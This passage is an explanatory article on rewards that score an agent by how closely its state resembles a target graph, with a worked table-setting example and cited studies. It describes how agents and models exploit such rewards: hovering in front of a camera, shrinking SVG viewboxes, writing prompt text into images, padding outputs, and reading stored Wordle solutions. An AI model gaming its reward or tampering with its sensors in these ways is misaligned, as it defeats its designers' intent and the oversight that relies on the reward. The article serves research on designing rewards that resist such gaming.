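# Rewards for resembling a target state, and how approximate matching lets agents game them

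## What it means to reward an agent for resembling a target

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function returns a number for what happened, and training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) so that it collects more reward. The reward function therefore determines which behaviour counts as best, as Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) point out in *Story Shaping*.

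One way to set an agent's reward is to describe the state the designer wants and score how closely the actual state resembles that description. A household robot might get more reward the more its table looks like a laid table. The comparison is usually approximate, since sensors err and no two laid tables are exactly alike. A table can therefore be wrong in a way that matters and still score almost as well as the right one. Because training favours behaviour that scores highly, the robot can learn to produce such tables.

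An attributed graph is a convenient way to describe a state. It consists of objects (nodes), relations between pairs of objects (edges), and labels on both. *Graph Edit Distance Reward* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a triple $G=(V,\alpha,\beta)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes, $\alpha$ gives each node its label, and $\beta$ gives each pair of nodes the label of the relation between them. For example, "plate on mat" has two nodes and one edge. The designer supplies a target graph. A perceiver, such as a camera with an object detector or a parser reading text, supplies a perceived graph of the actual state. The matcher compares the two and returns a similarity score, where 1 means a perfect match.

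Many matchers compute a distance instead, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows with every discrepancy. Chen and colleagues convert this to a reward by setting the reward to 1 minus the distance. But if each discrepancy adds 1 to the distance, a state with two discrepancies gets a reward of −1, so someone has to choose how much each discrepancy adds or divide by a maximum, and the choice matters. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (2022), a contest in which agents build block structures, uses 1 minus a normalised Hamming distance, which is roughly the share of positions where the built and wanted structures differ. If a target has 18 blocks in a grid of 1,000 cells and the normaliser counts every cell, an agent that builds nothing has a similarity of 0.982.

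The true goal is what the designer wants, and the target graph only describes it. A false match is a state that fails the true goal but that the matcher accepts or scores highly. *Visual Room Rearrangement* (2021) can produce false matches because it counts two poses of an object as equal when the volume they share is at least half of the volume they jointly cover, even if the object faces a completely different way. The difference in direction is harmless for a football but may matter for a lamp turned to the wall.

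Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designer intended. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, make instances countable by defining them as actions that the evaluation function scores highly but that developers or users did not intend.

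In a Lego task collected by Krakovna and colleagues, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one but rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over. In a grasping task from the same collection, where human judgements supplied the reward, the agent hovered its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The Lego reward described the goal poorly, whereas the grasping goal was described adequately but judged from a misleading view. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes mainly between flawed reward signals and environments that allow glitches and shortcuts, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environments jointly specify a task.

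Frontier models show the same problem as old robotics demos. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of eight settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with further reinforcement learning on reasoning gamed its specification 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

There is also a formal version. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

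$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the total reward a policy can expect, with later rewards discounted. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy pays only for the attic, then cleaning the attic beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which is backwards. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal exists. So an incomplete description isn't automatically gameable; it depends on how much the omissions weigh together against the items that remain. (Across all stochastic policies, Skalse and colleagues prove, only trivial or equivalent rewards escape.)

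### Who builds the graph

Rewards of this kind are used in two settings. In the physical setting, an agent changes the world and a separate perceiver builds the graph. For example, *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard task in which a robot must bring an environment into a specified state, such as by setting a table. The specification can be a set of object poses, an image, a sentence, or a list of predicates such as on(plate1, table1). The score is the share of yes-or-no tests that the final state passes, but an agent that wrecks the rest of the room along the way gets zero.

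The closest published design for a reward used in training, rather than for grading finished episodes, is Story Shaping, which was built for text games. Peng and colleagues extract a target graph from a short story about, for example, getting ready for work. As the agent plays, a language model answers questions like "What am I carrying?" and the answers form the perceived graph. The agent earns a bonus on top of the game score whenever a new relation in the perceived graph also occurs in the target graph. In the game *9:05*, the shaped agent and the ordinary one both won every time, but the shaped agent took 16.3 steps on average against 7.25, because it did story-like things such as showering first. Its "commonsense score" was 3.9 against 0.4, but that score is the graph bonus itself, so it mostly confirms that the agent learned to collect the bonus. The better evidence comes from human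 readers, 64% of whom judged the shaped agent's play to have more common sense, against 9% for the other. None of these measurements tests whether an agent collects the bonus while missing the story's point. A follow-up, *Dialogue Shaping* (2023), keeps the reward but obtains the target graph by having ChatGPT question a game character.

In the writing setting, a model produces what the matcher compares. It may write a graph directly, or write code or a design from which a program derives one. *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model called R1-SGG to list the objects in a photograph and the relations between them, and rewards it for the relations it recovers from a reference graph. *MomaGraph* (Ju, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model for household robots to write a graph of the objects relevant to a chore, with a reward that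 combines agreement on the action, the edges and the nodes.

*Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026) also rewards resemblance to a target, but its output is a design for a brick model, and it compares occupied volumes instead of graphs. A structure can fill the right volume and still consist of plain vertical stacks, with no brick bridging the seam between neighbouring stacks. A reward based on shape alone would count this as a match, so the reward also includes separate terms for interlocking and for holding together in one piece.

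The settings differ in how an agent can game the reward and how much effort that takes. A robot has to move things, which takes time and can go wrong, and its score depends on a perceiver that it may be able to fool, as the hovering hand did. A model that writes its own graph has no camera to fool, but it can produce any graph in a few lines of text, and writing twenty relations takes little more effort than writing five. Ju and colleagues penalize overlong output.

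Most of the measured evidence comes from language models, or from rewards based on learned representations of images. Experiments that reward an agent for graph similarity in a physical scene, and then check for gaming, are scarce. Even studies that compare scene graphs tend to use the comparison for something other than reward. In *Sequential Manipulation Planning on Scene Graph*, Jiao, Niu and colleagues (2022) compute an edit distance between a scene's graph and a goal graph, on both real and simulated robots, but they use the edits as steps of a plan and don't train a policy on the distance.

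### Why designers pay for resemblance

Researchers reward agents for resembling a target mainly because showing a target is easier than writing a rule. A hand-written reward for "the table is laid" needs its own code for finding plates and forks in camera images, or extra sensors on the table. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, avoid this by giving the robot a modest number of examples of success and letting it ask the user about a few further states. *Perceptual Reward Functions* (2016) argued early on that visual goal templates are a more natural way to express a task. *TarGF* (2022) replaces the single target with a set of example arrangements, and the agent moves objects to make the scene more like them.

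An example is convenient to give, but it can fit more than one rule. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) shows a triangle placed between a circle and a square. The demonstrator may have wanted it right of the circle and left of the square, or just anywhere close to the square. Both readings fit the demonstration, but they can require different placements once the circle and square move. The paper's method proposes a graph of the relations that matter, then shows the user new arrangements and asks whether they are acceptable. Writing the target graph by hand removes some of the ambiguity, but it brings back part of the work that giving an example saves, and the author can still forget something.

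Graded scores are also supposed to make learning easier. An agent that gets 1 for a perfect table and 0 for everything else may never score a 1, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues used the edit-distance reward because they judged an exact-match reward too coarse for editing scene graphs. *IGLU 2022* (2022), a later round of the block-building contest, describes an agent rewarded according to how far each block lands from its proper place.

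The evidence for this second attraction is more mixed than its popularity suggests. Chen, Wu and colleagues trained R1-SGG with a strict reward, which counts a relation only if all three of its labels match exactly and both objects are roughly in the right place, and with a soft one, which gives credit for near-synonyms and partial overlap. The strict reward recovered 23.75% of the reference relations and the soft one 21.92%. The gap was wider when results were averaged over relation types, which gives rare types as much weight as common ones (11.43% against 5.61%). An intermediate version recovered slightly more relations overall than the strict reward (24.05%) but had a lower average across types (9.61%). The comparison isn't quite neutral, since the strict reward uses nearly the same criterion as the final test, and even the strict reward gives a higher score for three correct relations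 than for two. Still, the results weaken the idea that a smoother score is better in itself.

Partial credit may also provide little information. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) logged a score from 0 to 1 for each of its simulated tasks. When the task was to hang up a tool, 80% of episodes scored exactly one third, the minimum for that task. When it was to plug in a USB-C connector, only 3% of scores were strictly between 0 and 1. The study's headline results don't use these scores, so these figures are evidence about how much information such scores can give a learner, not how well it would learn from them.

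Intermediate rewards can change which policy is best. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game that rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent went in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race.

### A table setting and five ways to get it wrong

Laying a table is a small example that shows how matchers differ. It has some precedent in *CaPo* (2024), which uses a household benchmark where "set up a dinner table" means that a plate and a fork are on the table.

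The target graph has six objects: mat, plate, fork, knife, cup and water. It has five relations:

- plate on mat
- fork left of plate
- knife right of plate
- cup behind plate
- water in cup

The perceiver reports only these types of object and these types of relation (on, left of, right of, behind, in), so a jug or a candle on the table does not appear in the perceived graph. We also assume that a correctly laid table yields exactly the five relations above, not others that follow from them, such as "fork left of knife". The true goal is a place where a guest can sit down, eat, and drink from the cup, with the cutlery on the customary sides and nothing in the way.

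| State | What is on the table | Relations in the perceived graph |
|---|---|---|
| START | All six objects, not yet arranged | None |
| EMPTY CUP | All six objects; the water is not in the cup | Plate on mat, fork left of plate, knife right of plate, cup behind plate |
| SWAPPED | All six objects; fork and knife have changed places | Plate on mat, knife left of plate, fork right of plate, cup behind plate, water in cup |
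| TWO CUPS | Seven objects: an empty cup behind the plate, a full cup elsewhere | Plate on mat, fork left of plate, knife right of plate, first cup behind plate, water in second cup |
| CLUTTERED | All six objects, crowded together | The five target relations and fifteen others, such as water on plate |

START is the agent's starting state, and it matters because some matchers give credit for having the right objects in the room. In EMPTY CUP, the job is almost finished. In SWAPPED, every object is present and every type of relation occurs as often as it should, but two of the relations involve the wrong objects.

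TWO CUPS is the subtle case, because every line of the target list holds of some cup, yet the cup behind the plate is empty. CLUTTERED has the opposite problem from EMPTY CUP, because it contains everything the designer asked for and fifteen extra relations. Producing those extra relations on a real table would take a spill, some jostled cutlery and a perceiver that counts relations generously, but a model that writes its own graph can simply list them.

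### When a false match becomes an exploit

All five states are wrong, but a high-scoring wrong state doesn't cause a problem in training if the right state scores higher and is just as easy to reach, because a policy that maximises reward will reach the right state. A false match becomes an exploit only if it yields more reward than the true goal after accounting for effort and risk.

Write $s_f$ for the score of the false match, $p_f$ for the chance that an attempt to reach it succeeds, and $c_f$ for whatever the attempt costs in reward, with $p_g$ and $c_g$ for the true goal, which scores 1. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the false match is an exploit when

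$$p_f\,s_f - c_f > p_g - c_g .$$

Suppose an agent can always reach a false match that scores 0.9, and one more step would complete the true goal, which scores 1. That step succeeds 70% of the time. If a failure ruins the table and forfeits the score, trying earns 0.7 on average, so the policy scores higher by stopping at the false match. If a failure leaves the table as it was, trying earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 on average, so the false match is not an exploit, even though the matcher is the same.

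Delay works in the same direction. Many training set-ups discount later rewards, for instance by 1% per step. A perfect score that arrives twenty steps later is then worth about 0.82 now, less than an immediate 0.9. (Training can also get stuck on a false match that does not pay better, simply because it never finds the way to the right state. That is a failure of learning, and it calls for a different remedy.)

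There is decent evidence that effort matters in practice, though it comes from language-model agents on tasks with planted shortcuts, not from graph matchers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made its tasks harder to complete honestly and left the available exploits unchanged. Exploit rates rose for every model, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.6% to 3.4% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead varied how hard it was to cheat. Its agents played the word game Wordle with the solution stored in the file system at one of six levels of difficulty, from in the open to encrypted and buried among many folders. The rate of cheating fell steadily as the file became harder to access. Two models, qwen-3.6 and kimi-2.5, cheated in every game at the easiest level and in none at any harder level.

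## Describing the target and building the perceived graph

The matcher's only inputs are the two graphs it compares. If a good table and a bad one produce the same perceived graph, every matcher gives them the same score, however it counts or weights the relations. A better similarity measure therefore can't make up for a careless description or a perceiver that misses things.

### What the target leaves out

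The target for the laid table lists five relations, none of which concerns the plate's condition, so a cracked plate on the mat scores 1, just like a whole one. Such an omission sets $s_f = 1$ in the inequality for exploits, so the false match is an exploit if it takes less effort or is more reliable than doing the job properly.

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and the robot can either lower the plate gently in ten steps or drop it from a few centimetres up in four. If the plate ends up on the mat 95% of the time either way, lowering it earns 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 and dropping it earns 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91. Training therefore favours dropping the plate, since the reward includes no penalty for cracking it.

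No designer can list everything that a good table requires. Most omissions are harmless because the robot gains nothing by getting the omitted property wrong. For example, it has no reason to change the plate's color. The dangerous omissions are properties that a shortcut would spoil, so it helps to start from the shortcuts. A few drops of water satisfy "water in cup" and take less time to pour than a full cup. The robot may also save time by taking the nearest fork, even if it is dirty.

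To add a missing property, the target graph needs a new label, such as "intact" on the plate, and the perceiver has to be able to report it. The label is useless if the camera can't resolve a hairline crack. If the perceiver reports "intact" by default, it will keep accepting cracked plates, and if it never reports "intact", the agent can't get a perfect score.

Another option is to assume by default that whatever the target doesn't mention should stay as it was. Netanyahu and colleagues grade their agents partly in this way. A final state earns 1 if it meets the goal, minus 0.02 for each unit of distance between an object's starting and final positions. This discourages needless rearrangement, but the default protects only properties that somebody measures, so an agent loses nothing for dropping a plate if it lands in the right place.

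### Different states, same graph

Coarse labels have the same effect as omissions. *GORDON* (2026), a method that learns rewards for robot manipulation from demonstrations, describes the relation between two objects by the distance between their bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around them. A distance has no direction. The edge between plate and fork is the same whether the fork lies five centimetres to the left or five to the right, so if fork and knife swapped places, only the labels on the objects themselves could reveal it. (*GORDON* then turns the graph into a learned embedding, which can merge further states.)

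*Chart2SVG* (2026), which trains a model to redraw charts from images, notes that small geometric errors in marks, ticks or labels can alter the data while the chart stays similar at a coarse level. For example, a bar drawn slightly too short shows the wrong value.

*StructRL* (Nowak, 2026) measured how much damage merging states can do, though for a planner and not for a reward. The agent moves through small grid worlds with tasks such as fetching a key and opening a door. The method reduces each observation to a node that records the agent's position, its heading, what it carries and the state of the doors, and a planner picks an action for each node. With the full description, the agent's learning score (the area under its success curve during training) was 0.69. Without the heading, it was 0.00 in all ten runs. An agent facing a door and an agent facing a wall then shared a node, although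 they needed different actions. Along the best path, 39% of the merged nodes required conflicting actions. When the nodes recorded only position and carried object, the figure was 50%, and the learning score was again zero.

It was easy to see that Nowak's planner had failed, because its agent never reached the goal. Failure is harder to notice when the reward is computed from merged states, because the agent still receives reward and the training curve keeps rising.

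Nowak also offers a test that needs only recorded data. In a world without randomness, the same action at the same node should always lead to the same next node. If it doesn't, the node combines states that differ. In a maze where the agent pushes a ball and each node is a square cell, only 59% of transitions, on average, went to the most common next cell. However, the test can miss differences that matter for rewards. A cracked plate slides and stacks much like a whole one, so a description that gives both the same graph would pass. A person has to look at pairs of states that share a graph and judge whether they are equally good for the true goal.

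### One example fits many targets

When a designer supplies an example instead of a list of relations, an algorithm chooses the relations. Netanyahu and colleagues' question-asking method, Graph-based Equivalence Mappings (GEM), begins with an edge between every pair of objects. A learned function scores each edge using only the states of its two objects, such as their positions and orientations, and the reward is the average of these scores. GEM first fits the function to a single demonstration. The resulting reward is reliable only for states like those in the demonstration.

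GEM then loosens the target step by step. Each proposed change deletes an edge, lets the two objects in a relation rotate around each other, or lets the distance between them vary. GEM retrains the reward with this change and searches for an arrangement that scores high under the new reward and low under the current one. The user says whether that arrangement is acceptable. If it is, GEM adopts the looser target; if not, it keeps the current one and stores the arrangement as a counterexample.

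The choice of question matters a lot. GEM's questions are about arrangements on which the two descriptions disagree, because a false match would appear there if the looser description were wrong. In eight simulated tasks with an automatic judge, the initial reward did not lead to the goal in new surroundings, and GEM's questions improved it greatly. Asking about random arrangements instead did not produce a reward that generalised. Three people then answered 30 questions each on a ninth task, and GEM correctly identified that only the relation between two circles mattered and that its direction could vary.

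There are two reasons for caution. GEM adopts a looser target after a single yes, so approval of one acceptable arrangement can remove a relation that matters elsewhere. The number of possible targets also grows quickly. Each pair of objects can have no edge, or an edge with any of four combinations of the two freedoms, so three objects, which form 3 pairs, give $5^3 = 125$ candidates. The table's six objects form 15 pairs and give $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion, but thirty yes-or-no answers can separate at most about one billion. Netanyahu and colleagues suggest ruling out edges between distant objects, or learning one place setting first and then treating it as a single object. Neither helps with the cracked plate, since GEM asks about and loosens only spatial relations.

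### Changing the state, the sensor or the rendering

An agent can get "water in cup" into the perceived graph by pouring water, which changes the state. It can also tape a photograph of a full cup over the camera lens, which changes what the sensor records. If the table is a drawing that the agent writes as code, the agent may be able to choose settings that make an empty cup and a full one look alike when rendered.

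Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) formalize the photograph case in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward function relies on a relationship between its input and the features that matter for the task. An agent tampers with the input if it changes this relationship beyond the range the designer intended. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

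In the worked example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, and the reward depends on the diamonds visible there. Two special squares add fake diamonds or fake rocks to the agent's view, like pictures taped to its lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

By this definition, EMPTY CUP involves no tampering. The perceiver's description of the table is correct, but the matcher accepts states that differ too much from the target. Designers can use this distinction to decide which component to repair, since a stricter matcher would not help if a photograph of a perfect table fooled the perceiver.

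Camera placement also affects the robot's incentive to tamper. If the robot steers by the same camera that feeds the reward, covering the lens blinds the robot, which gives it some reason to leave the lens alone. A separate camera removes that reason, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger. A ceiling camera may still be worth having for its better view, but it should be out of the robot's reach.

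Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies. The reward can depend on the whole history of actions and observations instead of only the latest picture, so that a table that suddenly looks perfect as an arm passes the lens earns nothing. The reward can also depend on the agent's internal estimate of the state, which may remain accurate even when the agent has spoiled the picture. But the reward function then has to interpret that estimate correctly, or the agent can exploit the errors. The analysis shows which incentives are possible but doesn't measure how often trained agents act on them.

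The best-known practical case is an older one, in which a robot hand hovered in front of an object instead of grasping it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched two short clips and picked the one closer to the goal, and the system fitted a reward function to these choices. A single camera image contains little information about depth, so a hand around an object and a hand in front of it can look the same. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. A perceiver that builds graphs could use a second camera or a pressure sensor in the gripper for the same purpose.

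It's debatable whether the robot hand tampered with anything. It left the camera as it was and found a position that looked right from one angle, so the case is somewhere between a sensor exploit and ordinary merging of states.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent can't learn for itself which rewards to distrust without further assumptions. The paper distinguishes the true reward of a state from the observed reward, which a sensor error may have changed. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

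Their theorem is about regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. If any sensor error is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward of every state is 1 minus the original, and the sensor errors produce the same observations. A policy behaves identically in both worlds, so the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. The robot therefore cannot rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is the error.

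For their positive results, Everitt and colleagues assume that errors affect a limited number of states and that the designers may have made some states safe from error. For a table-laying robot, safe states could be tables that a person has inspected, photographed by a camera that the robot can't touch. Everitt and colleagues reject the natural assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because in all their examples a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and little or no true reward.

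### When the output controls its own rendering

Models that write drawings as code provide clearer evidence than robots do. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that describes a picture as shapes. A program renders the code as pixels, and the reward depends mainly on how closely the result resembles a given image or text. The similarity measures compare pixels and embeddings instead of graphs, but the renderer plays the same role as a perceiver, and the models found ways to exploit it.

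The first exploit used the viewbox, a line in the file that sets the drawing's range of coordinates. The training program rendered the drawing at the resolution given in this line and shrank the original image to the same size before comparing them. The model learned to declare a viewbox one unit wide and one unit high, which removed most of the detail from both images and made the reward artificially high. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the size and proportions of the original image. *RULER* (2026), a later method for drawing from text, likewise renders every file at a fixed size, 512 × 512 pixels, on a white background.

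In the second exploit, the model had to draw what a text prompt described, and it wrote the prompt into the picture. Part of the reward came from CLIP, a neural network that gives matching images and texts similar embeddings, and an image containing the prompt's words matches the prompt well. Rodriguez and colleagues now delete text elements from the file before rendering and have added a vision-language model as a further judge. Deletion is crude because some drawings, such as a stop sign, need text. *RULER* leaves text in place and has its judge give lower scores to drawings that spell out a concept instead of showing it.

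A third failure came from a term that rewards short code. With $L$ for the length of the model's code and $L^*$ for the length of the reference code, the term is

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\; L - L^*/2)}{L^*}\right)^2 .$$

Code the same length as the reference scores 0.75, and code half as long scores 1. During training the model wrote shorter and shorter files until its output became unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to a continuing incentive to shrink the code below half the reference length. But the formula keeps the length term at 1 below that point, so it seems likelier that the term pushed the length down to half and then did nothing to prevent further shortening. They tried a fixed reward of −1 for anything shorter than half. A more stable solution was to give the length term a weight of only 0.1 early in training and raise it gradually.

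Other systems guard against drawings that are too complex or too simple. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, found that their model tended to stack redundant shapes during training, so they give full marks for length up to 1.5 times the reference and none beyond three times. The judge in *GVR-Coder* (2026) deducts points for flaws such as overlapping elements, which could favor very simple drawings because they have few places for flaws. *GVR-Coder* therefore also rewards drawings for having at least 80% as many elements as the reference. The count comes from the code, so it would presumably include shapes hidden behind other shapes.

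*GeoSVG-RL* (2026), which trains a model to draw diagrams, uses two perceivers, each covering something the other would miss. It checks the picture in a browser to see whether text fits inside its boxes, because text size depends on the font, and it reads the connections between boxes from the code. But a white connection on a white background would still be in the code, so a designer who relies on parsed connections should also check that they are visible.

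### Output that does not render

Some output produces no picture, so the reward needs a rule for that case. In *ReLook*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write web pages. A vision-language model scored each page from three screenshots, taken, for example, just after loading and one and two seconds later. If any required screenshot was invalid, the reward was zero. Adding this rule raised the average score on a benchmark of 300 tasks slightly, from 24.89 to 25.84 out of 100.

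Because the rule gives failed pages zero reward, the model received many zeros early in training and had little to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore told the model in every prompt to write code that a browser can execute. The share of valid renders rose from about 40% to about 80% over training. They attribute the rise to the prompt, but giving failed pages no reward also encourages the model to write code that renders.

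Giving zero to a file that crashes works only if zero is the lowest possible score. Some of Rodriguez and colleagues' reward terms go down to −1, so a model could learn to produce a file that crashes, which scores zero, rather than a poor drawing that scores −0.3. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving missing or unrenderable code −0.5, which is lower than any rendered drawing can score. Penalties can backfire in other ways. When Li and colleagues penalised revisions that made a page worse, the agent revised less often, so they replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts only revisions that improve the score.

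It also matters how the check enters the reward. *GeoSVG-RL* adds up its terms, so a file that renders but shows the wrong diagram still collects the points for rendering. *Back2Struct* (2026) multiplies the similarity by 1 if the file renders and by 0 if it doesn't, so rendering earns nothing by itself. It also subtracts the score that an image without content would get:

$$R = \frac{\text{sim} - \text{sim}_{\varnothing}}{1 - \text{sim}_{\varnothing}},$$

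with negative values set to zero. The same correction would help in the block-building example, where an agent that built nothing had a similarity of 0.982. After the correction it scores 0, and an agent that places 9 of the 18 blocks correctly scores 0.5 instead of 0.991.

### A checklist for both inputs

For the target graph:

- List the shortcuts that would save the agent time, effort or risk. For each one, name the property it would spoil, and make sure that the target includes this property and the perceiver can report it.
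- Decide whether things that the target doesn't mention may change or must stay as they were.
- Collect pairs of different states that produce the same graph, and ask someone who knows the true goal whether both are acceptable.
- If the target comes from an example, ask about arrangements on which rival readings disagree, and ask more than once before dropping a relation.

For the perceived graph:

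- List everything about the measurement that the agent or its output can influence, such as viewpoint, lighting, resolution, canvas size, fonts and the moment of capture. Fix these settings outside the agent's control.
- Score an empty output and the untouched starting state. If either scores well, subtract that score and rescale.
- Give failed renders and missing sensor readings the lowest score on the scale.
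- Where one sensor or parser can miss something important, add another that works differently, and look at the cases where they disagree.
- Keep a set of states that a person has inspected, as test cases for the perceiver.

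## Scoring by counting matched relations

The simplest matcher checks which of the target's relations occur in the perceived graph. Let $T$ be the set of target relations, $P$ the set of perceived relations, and $M$ the number of matches. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{M}{|T|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{M}{|P|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2M}{|T| + |P|}.$$

Recall is the share of target relations that the matcher finds. Precision is the share of perceived relations that the target contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high. If the perceived graph has no relations, precision is 0/0, which we set to 0.

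Suppose two relations match whenever their three labels agree. The five tables then score as follows:

| State | Matches | Perceived relations | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EMPTY CUP | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 |
| SWAPPED | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TWO CUPS | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CLUTTERED | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Recall gives full marks to both TWO CUPS and CLUTTERED. F1 gives CLUTTERED a lower score, but it still gives full marks to TWO CUPS and 0.89 to a table with nothing to drink.

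### Splitting one object's duties

TWO CUPS scores 1 because the matcher compares labels without checking that both cup relations involve the same cup. A robot can therefore score 1 by putting an empty cup behind the plate and leaving the full one where it is, which is safer than carrying the full cup across the table and risking a spill.

One-to-one matching closes this gap by pairing each perceived object with at most one target object, and each target object with at most one perceived object. "Water in cup" has no match if the target's cup is paired with the empty cup, and "cup behind plate" has no match if it is paired with the full one. Either way, four relations match, so recall, precision and F1 are all 0.8.

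The choice of assignment matters, though. Many systems pair objects with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the assignment with the lowest total cost, usually based on labels and positions. Suppose the cost uses only labels, and a correctly laid table has a spare empty cup at the far end. The two cups tie, and if the algorithm picks the spare one, neither cup relation matches and the correct table gets a recall of 0.6. Choosing the assignment that matches the most relations avoids this. With two cups there are only two assignments to try, but the number grows quickly as more objects share a label.

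Duplicate objects have inflated scores in practice. In panoptic scene graph generation, a model divides a photograph into regions, called masks, and names the relations between them. Lorenz, Pest and colleagues (2024), in *A Fair Ranking and New Model for Panoptic Scene Graph Generation*, found that the usual scoring rule treated multiple masks for one object as separate objects, which gave a model several attempts at the same relation. In their example, a model rates "eating" as more likely than "drinking" for a person and a bottle, but it outputs three masks for the person and gets credit for "drinking" through one of them. Its recall is 100% under the usual rule and 0% when each object is allowed only one mask and each pair only one relation.

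When Lorenz and colleagues then rescored published models, recall averaged over relation types fell by up to 19.3 percentage points for models that produce masks and relations together. *DSFlash* (2026) adopts the corrected rule and notes that some recent methods with top reported scores still output several masks per object. These test scores don't show that any model learned to duplicate objects to raise them, but a training reward based on the uncorrected rule would directly encourage duplicates.

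### Overfilling

Overfilling means reporting extra relations in the hope that some match. Under recall, a guess with probability $q$ of matching another target relation adds $q/|T|$ to the expected score, and a wrong guess subtracts nothing. The best policy is therefore to report every relation that has any chance of being right.

Under F1, a guess has to be likely enough. One more relation changes the expected score from $2M/(|T|+|P|)$ to $2(M+q)/(|T|+|P|+1)$, which is an improvement exactly when

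$$q > \frac{M}{|T|+|P|} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

A model with an F1 of 0.9 gains from a guess only if the guess has more than a 45% chance of matching, while a model with an F1 of 0.2 gains from any guess with more than a 10% chance. F1 therefore discourages overfilling more in good models than in bad ones, and barely discourages it early in training, when scores are close to zero.

One-to-one matching doesn't prevent overfilling either. *SpatialThinker* (Batra, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write a scene graph of a picture and then answer a multiple-choice question about it. Part of the reward measured how well the boxes around the model's objects fitted the reference boxes. The Hungarian algorithm paired each reference box with at most one of the model's boxes, but the reward didn't penalize surplus boxes, and writing more of them improved the best fit. The model filled its graphs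 with invented objects. Its accuracy on the questions was 23.7%, compared with 74.9% without this reward.

Batra and colleagues then added a reward for writing the right number of objects and relations, which raised accuracy to 61.7%. Further changes, such as limiting the reference to objects that the question concerns, raised it to 76.3%. But a count reward is a crude check, because SWAPPED has the right number of objects and relations and would get full marks.

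*VLM-R1* (2025) reports a similar failure in object detection. Its reward was mean average precision, a standard detection score, but the scoring software ignored any category missing from an image's reference. Listing absent objects therefore didn't lower the reward, and the model produced long lists with many duplicates. Its score on a filtered version of the COCO benchmark fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8 after. The remedy was to multiply the reward by $\min(1, |T|/|P|)$, where $T$ and $P$ now stand for reference and predicted objects. With this change, the model scored 21.1 after the same training.

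Applied to relation recall, this factor has a neat effect:

$$\frac{M}{|T|}\cdot\min\!\left(1, \frac{|T|}{|P|}\right) = \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision}).$$

CLUTTERED would score 0.25 and EMPTY CUP 0.8.

Both experiments involve models that write their own output, so a robot, for which extra relations take physical effort, may overfill less.

### Paying for precision

In *SceneGraphVLM*, Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin (2026) train a small vision-language model to write scene graphs for images and videos, using a reward designed to prevent overfilling. They argue that a reward based only on recall encourages a model to keep adding relations. They tested R1-SGG, the scene-graph model trained with recall rewards, on a benchmark of photographs. It had a relation recall of 0.364 but a precision of 0.105, so about one in ten of its relations matched the reference. Their own model had a recall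 of 0.217 and a precision of 0.338. However, its precision was already 0.272 before reinforcement learning, so the reward explains only part of the difference.

For a graph with at least one relation, the relation part of their reward is

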